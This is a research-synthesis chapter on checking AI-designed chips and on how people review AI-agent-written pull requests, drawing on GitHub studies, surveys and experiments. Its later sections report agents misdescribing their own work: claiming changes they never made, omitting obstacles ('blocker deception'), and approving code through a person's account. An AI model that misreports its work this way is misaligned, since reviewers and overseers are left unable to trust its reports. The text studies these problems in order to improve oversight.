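The case for checking a design early is much stronger for chips. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), which describes a chip-design agent from the company Verkor, puts the cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million. Sending a finished design to be manufactured, known as a tape-out, can cost tens of millions of dollars each time. Checking the design often takes more than half of total spending. A company can't patch a faulty chip, and may have to pay for new masks, the stencils the factory uses to print the circuits (*Design Conductor 2.0*, 2026).

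Engineers write code, usually in a language such as Verilog, to specify what a chip's circuits do on each clock cycle. Software converts this code into a network of logic gates and then into a physical layout. Before the design is sent for manufacture, engineers check it by simulation and formal verification, then decide whether to approve it.

In simulation, a computer runs the design on test programs and compares the results with those of a trusted model. Verkor's agent wrote a design for a small processor from a 219-word requirements document. Another instance of the agent reviewed the multiplier by tracing seven situations through it, one clock tick at a time, and found no critical problems. After writing the code, the agent compared the processor's behaviour with that of Spike, a simulator for the same instruction set. The design required the processor to discard instructions it had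 already fetched whenever the program jumped elsewhere. In one simulated run, the processor executed an instruction it should have discarded, an error that a reviewer could not have found by reading only the design.

The requirements also had to be measurable, because without a numerical limit on clock ticks per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects still need to guide such systems. Verkor's processor reached a finished layout but was not manufactured.

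Simulation covers only the cases that someone runs. Formal checking uses mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every possible input. One common form, equivalence checking, proves that a network of gates computes the same thing as the code it came from. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing AI agents for five weeks on a project that included a small processor, which was submitted to a shared manufacturing run. The proof checker Lean verified the path from specification to circuit for some parts, and equivalence checks covered the later conversions. Hickey reviewed the statements that the agents proved but none of the proofs. In the first version submitted, only 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements (32%) came from parts that Lean had checked, and agents wrote the rest as ordinary hardware code.

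A proof can't show that the specification describes what the customer wanted, so people still have to read the specification. *AuXSpec* (2026) provides a rare measurement of what this reading catches, though for software. People reviewed 300 programming problems with formal specifications and found 21 of the 22 that turned out to contain errors. The study also traced how 14 errors in the specifications themselves were found. Human review alone found nine, and in all nine a theorem had already been proved against the wrong statement. Proof attempts found two that the reviewers had missed, and both methods found the other three.

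Sign-off is the final decision to release the design for manufacture. Engineers normally require evidence that the chip works as intended, that every signal arrives on time and that the layout follows the factory's rules. AI reviewers can read the code before these expensive checks, but in *RTLReviewBench* (2026) the models that rarely missed bugs also often rejected correct designs.

Companies already use AI on chips that go into production. OpenAI says its own models sped up parts of the design of Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom in nine months. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that major changes continued up to the day the engineers froze the design, but does not explain how they checked the AI's contributions.

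### A cryptographic circuit that passed its standard tests

Research projects describe their checks in more detail. Many use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure by loading a new design. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), GPT or Claude models coordinated the design and review of a processor, and a Qwen model implemented it. A person set the goals, approved work and decided when to stop. The worker agents' record lists 115 simulations, 40 FPGA builds and only four runs on the physical board.

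*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code designed an FPGA circuit over six months for two cryptographic standards meant to withstand quantum computers. An engineer reviewed everything the agent produced before it reached the simulator, the build tools or the board. About half of the outputs whose edits the team tracked needed corrections.

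The design then had to pass four stages. In simulation, its output had to match a Python version of the standards byte for byte. It then had to pass known-answer tests, which use fixed inputs with known correct outputs, and match the Python version again on the physical board. The last stage was a long run of randomized inputs.

A serious fault got through the first three stages. To sign a message, the circuit generates a candidate signature, checks that all its values are within certain limits, and tries again if any are not. Because of a memory delay, the last one or two values in each group of 256 arrived after the circuit had accepted or rejected the candidate. This caused an error only when the one value out of range arrived late. In the case that exposed the fault, the circuit accepted the fifth candidate and produced an invalid signature, when it should have continued to the eighth.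 None of the known-answer tests triggered the error, but the randomized run did. After the repair, the circuit signed 301,343 messages without an error.

Park and colleagues argue that a more careful engineer wouldn't have closed this gap, because a fixed set of tests reaches only the paths that its inputs trigger. That is a good argument against relying on those tests. But the engineer had also reviewed the code that contained the fault, and someone who worked through the memory's timing could in principle have found it.

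The evidence from this project has other limits. The agent maintained both the Python version and the circuit, so it could have made the same mistake in reading the standards for both. This was also a single project, and the engineer who approved the work is the paper's first author.

In the team's log of 232 tasks, the agent succeeded at 85% of documentation tasks, but only 53% of tasks that involved fitting the circuit onto the chip and 50% of those that involved getting it to work on the board. In ten cases it confidently gave a wrong diagnosis. Park and colleagues recommend more thorough review of work that depends on the physical hardware, where the agent often can't observe what went wrong, though they haven't tested this rule on other projects.

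Because the circuit ran on an FPGA, the team could repair the signing fault by loading a new version. In a custom chip, the same fault would have been permanent, and correcting the circuit would have required new masks.

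## What the records show about people reviewing AI-written code

The engineer on the cryptographic project reviewed everything the agent produced before it ran. It is hard to find out how common this is for ordinary software, because most companies keep their code and reviews private. The main exception is public projects on GitHub, where anyone can see who proposed, commented on, approved and merged a change. Researchers have counted these records for tens of thousands of agent-written pull requests, but they disagree about whether people are reviewing agents' work more or less than they used to.

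### The dataset behind most of the studies

Much of this research uses the *AIDev* dataset (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had written by 1 August 2025. For 33,596 of these, the dataset also includes comments, a timeline of events and review verdicts, which are reviewers' formal responses, such as an approval or a request for changes. This smaller set comes from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like.

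*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tools wrote about 65% of the pull requests in this smaller set. The first paper on the dataset, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), gives 16 May 2025 as the release date of OpenAI's Codex, eleven weeks before collection stopped. An average over the whole set therefore mostly reflects how people used one new product in its first weeks.

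### How often a person takes part

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found review activity on 12,975 of the 33,596 pull requests (38.6%). Only AI reviewers took part in 7,625 of those reviews. People took part in the other 5,350, about 16% of all the pull requests.

That does not look like neglect once we compare it with how the same projects treat people's code. Duma and colleagues made this comparison in projects where they had pull requests from both agents and people.

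| Who took part in the review | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| **Pull requests** | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests in the data, a person took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. In the remaining projects, people took part in 10.2% of the agent-written ones. The projects with both kinds are probably larger and better staffed, since the original AIDev paper took its human-written pull requests for comparison from projects with at least 500 stars. The low overall rate of human participation seems to depend more on which projects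 adopted agents than on how reviewers treat an agent's code.

Within the shared projects, the difference is in how people took part. They were the only reviewers for 16.5% of human-written pull requests but 5.7% of agent-written ones. Duma and colleagues also sorted people's comments with a set of text rules, which agreed with a manual check in 96.5% of 800 cases. On agent-written pull requests, 25.9% of people's comments instructed an AI system, for example to fix a failed style check, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Nearly all the other comments were classed as "human review", a category that includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as well as detailed criticism, so it overstates how much evaluation took place.

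The counts don't show whether an instruction to an agent came from careful reading. Someone who writes "hold the invoice if there is no tax number" has found a fault and asked the agent to fix it, but someone who writes "fix the tests" may not have opened the code.

Duma and colleagues treat any pull request without comments as unreviewed, and they acknowledge that this misses silent approvals. It may miss other reviews too. They analysed 39,122 comments, exactly the number of general discussion comments in AIDev, which stores 28,875 review verdicts and 19,450 comments on particular lines in separate tables. If the study used only the discussion comments, some of the pull requests it counted as unreviewed had a formal approval or even a line-by-line critique.

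### Unreviewed merges became less common

Agarwal and colleagues followed a different sample for longer, as a basis for their theory of how AI changes code review. They drew 3,000 projects that had at least ten stars and had both agent-written and human-written pull requests between May and November 2025. They could retrieve 2,860 of them, and collected more than 2.5 million pull requests from those projects' histories up to February 2026.

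In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to roughly 12%, slightly below the rate for human-written changes, which held steady at about 14%. The share of projects that merged every agent-written change without review also fell, from 34% to 13%. The median agent-written change took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. Human-written changes still took longer, at about eight hours.

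Projects that skipped human review did so selectively. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without it, 41% of changes that reorganised existing code, and 25% of bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that teams were judging which changes carried less risk. Skipping review of tests may be a poor choice, though, because an incorrect test can pass an incorrect program, as happened with the invoice for a customer with no tax number.

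The fall to 12% also depends on a generous definition of review, which counts a change as reviewed even if the only person in its discussion is the developer who asked the agent to write it. Averaged across projects over the whole period, 40.1% of agent-written changes were reviewed only by that developer, compared with 21.5% of human-written changes whose author was the only person in the discussion. Reviews by other people grew too, but much more slowly.

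### Whether reviewers look less closely over time

Even if people review more, each review could be shallower. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 reviews submitted between January and July 2025 by 400 people in AIDev, each of whom had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. It compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
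|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

When Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, 52% of reviewers had become more approving of agent-written code and 28% less. The approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over these months, so reviewers had not just become more lenient in general. The typical agent-written change had not become smaller either.

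Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit. Reviewers who have approved many sound changes start to inspect the next one less closely before approving it. Their main argument is that the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They reason that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agent would have kept inspecting as closely as before. But better code also gets more approvals and fewer comments. All of the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin. This suggests a change in the reviewers rather than an improvement in one product, but all three products may have improved.

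The time data are ambiguous too. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time in the queue, so the increase could reflect a growing backlog, and it does not show how long anyone spent reading.

This trend is compatible with the one Agarwal and colleagues found, although they present theirs as its opposite. One study counts how many changes get any review, and the other tracks what experienced reviewers do when they review. A project could review nearly every agent-written change while its regular reviewers write less about each. The periods also barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, near the start of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found.

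The length of discussions is another indirect measure of reviewers' effort. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code from 300 active projects, covering 2022 to November 2025. Conversations in which a person reviewed an agent's code were 11.8% longer than those in which a person reviewed another person's. Since the conversations between people averaged only 1.76 comments, the difference is about one extra comment for every five conversations. Only 6,519 of the conversations collected, or 2.3%, began with a person reviewing an agent's code. Most of the rest were AI reviews of people's code or ordinary reviews between people.

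A longer conversation doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer examined the code more closely. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its edits into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then said that it couldn't, and much of the exchange was about what the agent could do.

Questions meant to understand the code or the reasons for it also made up a smaller share of people's opening comments on agent-written code (17%) than on human-written code (31%). Reviewers more often gave agents a suggestion without asking anything or naming a weakness (32.6% against 11.7%). This fits Duma and colleagues' finding that people spend part of the review directing the agent. Reviewers who ask fewer questions may also learn less about why the code works as it does.

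Zhong and colleagues could study only reviews in which somebody commented, and they identified agent-written code by the account that opened the pull request. If a developer had an agent write the code but opened the pull request from a personal account, they counted the code as human-written.

### Why the results reverse

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the developer who invoked an agent counts as the author of its code or as its first reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues' averages show how much this choice matters.

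| People in the discussion of a merged change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the developer who wrote the change or invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent-written changes get independent review more or less often than human-written ones depends on who counts as the author. If the developer is the author and the agent is a tool, someone other than the author reviewed 25.4% of agent-written changes, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent is the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the agent-written share rises to 65.5%.

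*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) found that a single person both reviewed and modified the agent's work in 78.9% of pull requests, and describes this as continued reliance on human review. A stricter reader could take it to mean that no second person looked at those changes.

Neither definition suits every kind of error. A developer who didn't write the code can read it fresh and may notice that the agent left out a condition. But if that developer mistakenly told the agent to take the tax number from the customer's account, they are unlikely to discover their own mistake by reading the code. For errors in the request or the plan, the developer is effectively the author. A second person is also necessary if review is meant to spread knowledge of the code through the team.

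The choice of projects and tools matters as much as the definition. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests for signs that a person had edited the code or given feedback that led to changes. The researchers found such signs in 29 of 49 pull requests by GitHub Copilot, 25 of 107 by Devin, and one of 167 by Codex. A sample with more Codex pull requests will therefore appear to have less human involvement. Chung and Hassan found a similar gap. Of the finished pull requests from OpenAI's tools, 76.5% were merged or closed with no recorded review phase, compared with 34.6% for Cursor.

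Even two samples from the same months can give opposite results. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) tested whether agents' changes get more outside review when they alter both the program and the files that control how it is built and released. They applied the same method to a newer version of AIDev and to another collection, MOSAIC-3M, using merged pull requests opened in June and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars. For changes that altered both, the share with outside review rose from 47.5% to 53.1% in AIDev but fell from 52.5% to 36.2% in MOSAIC-3M.

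Missing data may explain part of this. The AIDev version lacked lists of changed files for 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, so the study had to drop those pull requests. The study also included Cursor, which MOSAIC-3M does not cover.

Soualhi and Suleiman's comparison of agents with people is also less reassuring than the one by Duma and colleagues. Even among contributors who had no permission to change the project directly, the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for agents than for people. If people review 73% of human-written pull requests, about the overall rate in MOSAIC-3M, this difference would mean they review about half of the agents' pull requests.

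Who launches the agents may also matter. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that agent-written pull requests came from a project's own members or owners more often than human-written ones did. These people can often merge their own work, and a project with one maintainer may have nobody else to ask for a review. However, the launcher's role in the project accounted for at most about a tenth of the differences between projects.

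### Reading leaves no trace

A maintainer can read every line of a pull request and merge it without commenting. The developer may also have read the code in the coding tool before opening the pull request, which seems especially likely with products where a person starts the task and decides when to submit the result. The public history doesn't show either kind of reading.

People's accounts performed nearly all merges of AI-written code. Chung and Hassan found that agents made the first edits in at least 96% of pull requests from Copilot, Cursor and Devin, but that automated accounts merged fewer than 0.1%. So someone with authority over the project usually appears to have accepted the code. But merging takes only one click, so it is weak evidence of how carefully that person reviewed the code.

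Reviewers also make decisions before they write anything. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents generally did not reject code just because an AI wrote it. They said their willingness to review it depended on whether it had a limited scope, a clear explanation, evidence beyond passing automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain it later. A reviewer who sets aside a pull request because it lacks these has made a decision, but the record may show only a delay.

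Activity recorded as human can also be automated. Duma and colleagues removed hundreds of automated comments from accounts labelled as human, which they could find because the account names or messages looked automated. An agent that writes an ordinary review through a developer's account would be much harder to detect.

### What public records can't show about companies

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the private records of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 to 16 October 2026, people and agents merged 263 changes into the main version of the product, not counting routine updates by a dependency bot. Every change had an approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

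GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by Manji. Some relayed Manji's decision, and in others Manji had left the judgment to the agent, but nobody noted which were which. Manji could identify what the agents had done only by matching GitHub's records to saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. From GitHub's records alone, an outside researcher would have seen two people checking each other's work.

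The other 192 approvals, which came from two engineers' accounts, are also uncertain. One of the engineers told Manji that AI reviewers read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked their findings and decided whether to approve, usually after reading a good part of the changes but not every line. This engineer twice approved a change on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

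This is one very small company, and Manji ran the process being studied. The case still shows why the review rates from public projects don't apply to companies. Many public projects let a maintainer merge without asking anyone, so the share of changes with a review partly reflects people's habits. Where a company requires an approval for every merge, that share will be close to 100% however carefully people read the changes.

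Companies can also lose the evidence they have. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after about 30 days, which limited how far back Manji could look. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) notes that GitHub keeps its log of who approved a change for 180 days, and that the log doesn't distinguish an approval from a review that only left a comment. The pull request still shows the verdict, but not who or what decided it.

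A company can collect better evidence about its own reviews than outsiders can, as researchers at Google did with internal logs and interviews. It could also trace faults in released software back to the reviews where people missed them. The public studies by Duma, Agarwal and Yu and their colleagues measured how much people reviewed and how they responded, but not how many faults they caught or missed.

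## Why reviewers miss errors, and how trust goes wrong

Public records of approvals and comments don't show why someone who opened the invoice change would approve it with the wrong tax numbers. Agarwal and colleagues, whose counts of GitHub reviews supported opposite conclusions, collected engineers' explanations for such mistakes into a theory of cause and effect. Other researchers' experiments on code review support some parts of the theory better than others.

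### A theory drawn from engineers' own accounts

Agarwal and colleagues gathered 38,709 public documents that discussed code review. About four-fifths were Reddit threads, and the rest were blog posts and other articles. The researchers used a language model to filter out irrelevant documents, then randomly sampled 3,100 of the roughly 9,100 that remained from 2025 and 2026.

Three AI agents then labelled passages in each document and attached a verbatim quotation to every label. One read neutrally, one looked for ways AI harms review, and one for ways it helps. Working largely by hand, the researchers grouped thousands of labels into 26 factors, such as review load and reviewer skill, and drew 67 causal links between them. They stated their main claims as 17 propositions for later studies to test. The first seven concern why people miss errors in AI-written code.

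Agarwal and colleagues call this a proposed theory and did not test any of it. The documents record what engineers believe, and many of those writing about AI online are early adopters or companies with something to sell. Some of the posts may be AI-written.

### More changes than anyone can read carefully

According to proposition 1, reviewers with more to review look at each change less closely. Under proposition 2, a heavy load also lowers their motivation, which makes them read less closely too. Under proposition 3, spending more of the day on review to compensate also lowers motivation for the many engineers who prefer coding to reviewing.

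Suppose five engineers review all of each other's changes, and each engineer's agents open 3.5 changes a day. A careful review takes 45 minutes, according to one engineer in the documents.

3.5 changes × 45 minutes ≈ 2.6 hours of review per engineer per day

10 changes × 45 minutes = 7.5 hours of review per engineer per day

If each engineer adds ten changes a day, review fills nearly the whole working day. Hiring doesn't help if the new engineers run agents at the same rate, because each of them adds as many changes as they can review. If the team keeps review at 2.6 hours a day, reviewers have about 16 minutes for each change.

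This calculation is only an illustration, since small changes take less time and second rounds of review add more. But 45 minutes is a reasonable figure. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, timed developers reviewing programs of 75 to 528 lines without AI help and found an average of 42 minutes.

In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Only 2% said that reviewing this code was generally not challenging.

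These answers describe workload rather than missed faults. Complex code also strains a reviewer's attention, and an experiment on it comes closer to measuring missed faults. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants each accepted or rejected a proposed code revision. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was correct, and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

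### Code that looks right

Language models write tidy, conventional code even when it does the wrong thing. The lines that fetch the wrong tax number, for example, look as good as correct ones would. When a person misunderstands a task, their code often has other signs of trouble, such as confusing names or a clumsy structure, that prompt a reviewer to look harder. Proposition 4 is that the tidiness of model-written code leads people to read it less closely and so find fewer faults.

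Proposition 5 is that reviewers who are suspicious of AI-written code read it more closely, catch more faults and take longer. Proposition 6 is that suspicion can offset the effect of the code's polish, and that reviewers are more likely to be suspicious if they have seen an agent produce different results from one run to the next. An engineer who sees only one finished version of each change doesn't see that variation.

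*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about AI-assisted software development. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Respondents who said they read more carefully were less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship) and reported accepting buggy code less often (−0.53). However, respondents were rating themselves, and people who consider themselves careful may not know about every bug they let through.

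Most reviewers say they are suspicious. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if doubts remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
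| Would pause a review because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for them. Respondents may have exaggerated the contrast. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which reports on a survey of the same size, Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they always asked about human-written code first and that respondents knew the study was comparing it with AI-written code.

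Eye tracking suggests that suspicion changes how reviewers behave less than they think. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 practitioners from 20 organizations review four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

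Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one complex passage of 25 lines. Many also said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not show it. Short jumps between resting points indicate detailed reading and long jumps indicate skimming, and the jumps stayed about the same length. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

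The label also changed the criteria that twelve participants applied to the code. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. In the invoice change, the first group would probably have approved of the naming and missed the fault.

### Nothing to judge the code against

When an agent wrote the code, there may be nobody to ask why an odd line is there. According to Proposition 7, this missing intent slows reviews because the reviewer has to work out what the code is meant to do before judging whether it does it. It also makes reviews less effective, even when the reviewer tries hard, because the standard for judging the code is missing. Finally, it makes the work tedious, which lowers motivation.

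More time alone won't give reviewers the standard they need to judge the work. A reviewer could study the invoice code all afternoon without learning that some accounts cover several companies. The experiment with AI reviewers in *Review Beats Planning* is consistent with this, since review helped much more when the problems had detailed descriptions.

The label in Khojah and colleagues' experiment included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it in their reviews. Seven used it to understand what the code was for, five checked the code against it as a requirement, and two did both. Checking code against a prompt, like checking it against a plan, can't show whether the request itself was right.

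Many engineers now approve changes they only partly understand. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). Just 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most (82%) said that developers at their organization still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

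CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies conclude that their human reviewers can't cope. The 26% excludes respondents who were only fairly confident. The survey also did not test understanding, and confidence is a poor substitute for such a test.

### Too little trust

Rahman and colleagues describe two ways trust can go wrong. With over-trust, a reviewer approves plausible code without enough scrutiny. With under-trust, a reviewer rejects a useful change despite sufficient evidence that it works. Calibrated trust lies between them and depends on the quality of the code, the harm a fault could do and the strength of the evidence. A reviewer with calibrated trust might quickly approve an agent's change to the font on an invoice but insist on seeing where the tax number comes from.

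*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several earlier experiments that found some under-trust. In a study by Huang and colleagues that predates the current generation of AI, participants rejected code changes more often when the changes were labeled as coming from a machine. Gai and colleagues found that engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated programmers 9% less competent when their code was AI-assisted. Almost all of this penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools.

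Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, which contained eight planted bugs in total. For each piece, a randomly assigned label showed whether the author was a junior or senior engineer and whether the author had used AI.

The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author. Some engineers may not have noticed the label, because it appeared in the change description without highlighting. It also described a person who had used AI as a tool, so the result may not apply to code that an agent wrote and submitted by itself.

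Seniority did affect the ratings. Engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labeled as a junior engineer's work. This could matter for agents' code too, because an agent often submits its work through a developer's account. A senior engineer's title may make that code look better even when the engineer has barely read it.

The lack of an AI penalty is good news for developers who disclose AI use, but it doesn't show that reviewers check AI-written code well. The researchers measured ratings and the number of comments, not the number of bugs found. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. If familiarity with AI removes unfair suspicion, it may also remove some of the useful suspicion described in proposition 5.

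### Too much trust

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues did measure how many faults people found, but it tested AI help with reviewing rather than AI-written code. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, including logic errors, duplicated code and comments that didn't match the code. In 72 reviews, 29 developers either worked alone, started from a review by GPT-4, or started from a review that identified every planted issue. The researchers had written this last kind of review themselves but presented it as automatic.

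| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews had identified 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers had also searched as well as they did alone, and had been equally likely to find the issues that GPT-4 missed, the combined result would have been about 71%:

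1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.71

Developers who started from GPT-4's reviews found no more than developers who worked without help. They kept 89% of GPT-4's comments and mostly stayed with the parts of the code it had pointed to. Across all the reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone. The extra issues in the GPT-4 reviews were mostly minor. In one program, GPT-4 missed a serious bug that made a hexadecimal conversion use base 8 instead of base 16.

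The three groups reported nearly the same confidence, even though one had found everything and the other two had found half. The developers could not tell from their confidence how much they had missed.

Today's AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4, so the 42% figure is out of date. But the narrowing of attention is a human tendency and may persist with better tools. A reviewer who starts from an excellent AI review has even less reason to look elsewhere. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before they read the automated review. This wouldn't save time, but it would keep the reviewer's search more independent of the AI's.

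Writing code with AI can also make people overconfident. Rahman and colleagues cite a 47-person experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

### What calibration would require

It is hard to know how much to trust an agent when most of its changes are sound. If 19 out of 20 changes are correct, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 95% of the time while missing every fault. For the team of five with ten changes each, that would mean two or three faulty changes a day, yet close reading would usually find nothing wrong and so seem a waste of time. The habit that Yu and colleagues suspected among GitHub reviewers may form this way.

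To correct this, reviewers need to learn which of their approvals were mistakes. Few companies collect that information. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organization tracked defects that reached production, while 24% said it tracked no code review metrics.

Labeling code as AI-generated can make people check it more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 participants could not reliably recognize AI-generated code on their own. Telling them where the code came from increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance, but it also increased their mental workload. The extra workload may be acceptable when AI-generated code is rare. But at a company where agents write most of the code, the label would appear on nearly everything and would no longer help reviewers decide where to look.

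Better explanations don't always increase reliance either. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants decided whether to follow an AI's recommendation to accept or reject a change. Participants who saw the most elaborate explanations reported the highest trust but rejected the AI's advice more often. A detailed explanation may give reviewers more to disagree with, which is good when the advice is wrong. The result also suggests that surveys of trust may not reliably predict what reviewers will approve.

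### The agent's account of its own work

An agent usually writes the description of its own pull request, and a reviewer with 16 minutes may rely on it heavily. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared these descriptions with the code in 23,247 pull requests from the AIDev dataset. They gave each one a score between 0 and 1:

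score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part measures whether the description's length fits the amount of changed code. The file part measures whether the change touches the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests. The task part measures whether the wording fits the type of work, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues counted a score below 0.61 as a clear mismatch.

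By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly mismatched the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also read and classified 432 descriptions that were at least partly inaccurate. In 45.4% of these, the agent claimed changes it had not made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only generic or unfinished text.

Reviewers seem to have stopped many of the pull requests with bad descriptions. Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the others. But some of the rejected ones were probably unfinished drafts that nobody would have merged. The 115 mismatched pull requests that projects merged are more worrying, although they make up only about 0.5% of the whole set.

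*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more reassuring. It found that agents' descriptions were generally very similar in meaning to the code changes. However, neither method can establish that a description is true. The description "Adds the customer's tax number to invoices" would score well because it suits the size of the invoice change, the files it touches and the type of task, even if the code gives some customers another company's number. In a check, Gong and colleagues' score also caught only 55% of the mismatches that people had identified.

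Reviewers can compare an agent's false claim with the code, but they have more trouble noticing what the agent left out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

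Suppose an engineer asks an agent to test the invoice change on accounts that cover several companies. The agent can't find the file with those accounts, tests the change on ordinary accounts instead, and reports that all tests pass. The report is true, and nothing in the diff looks wrong. A log of the agent's commands would show the failed attempt to open the file. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 41 of 203 developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

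## When AI systems review AI-written code

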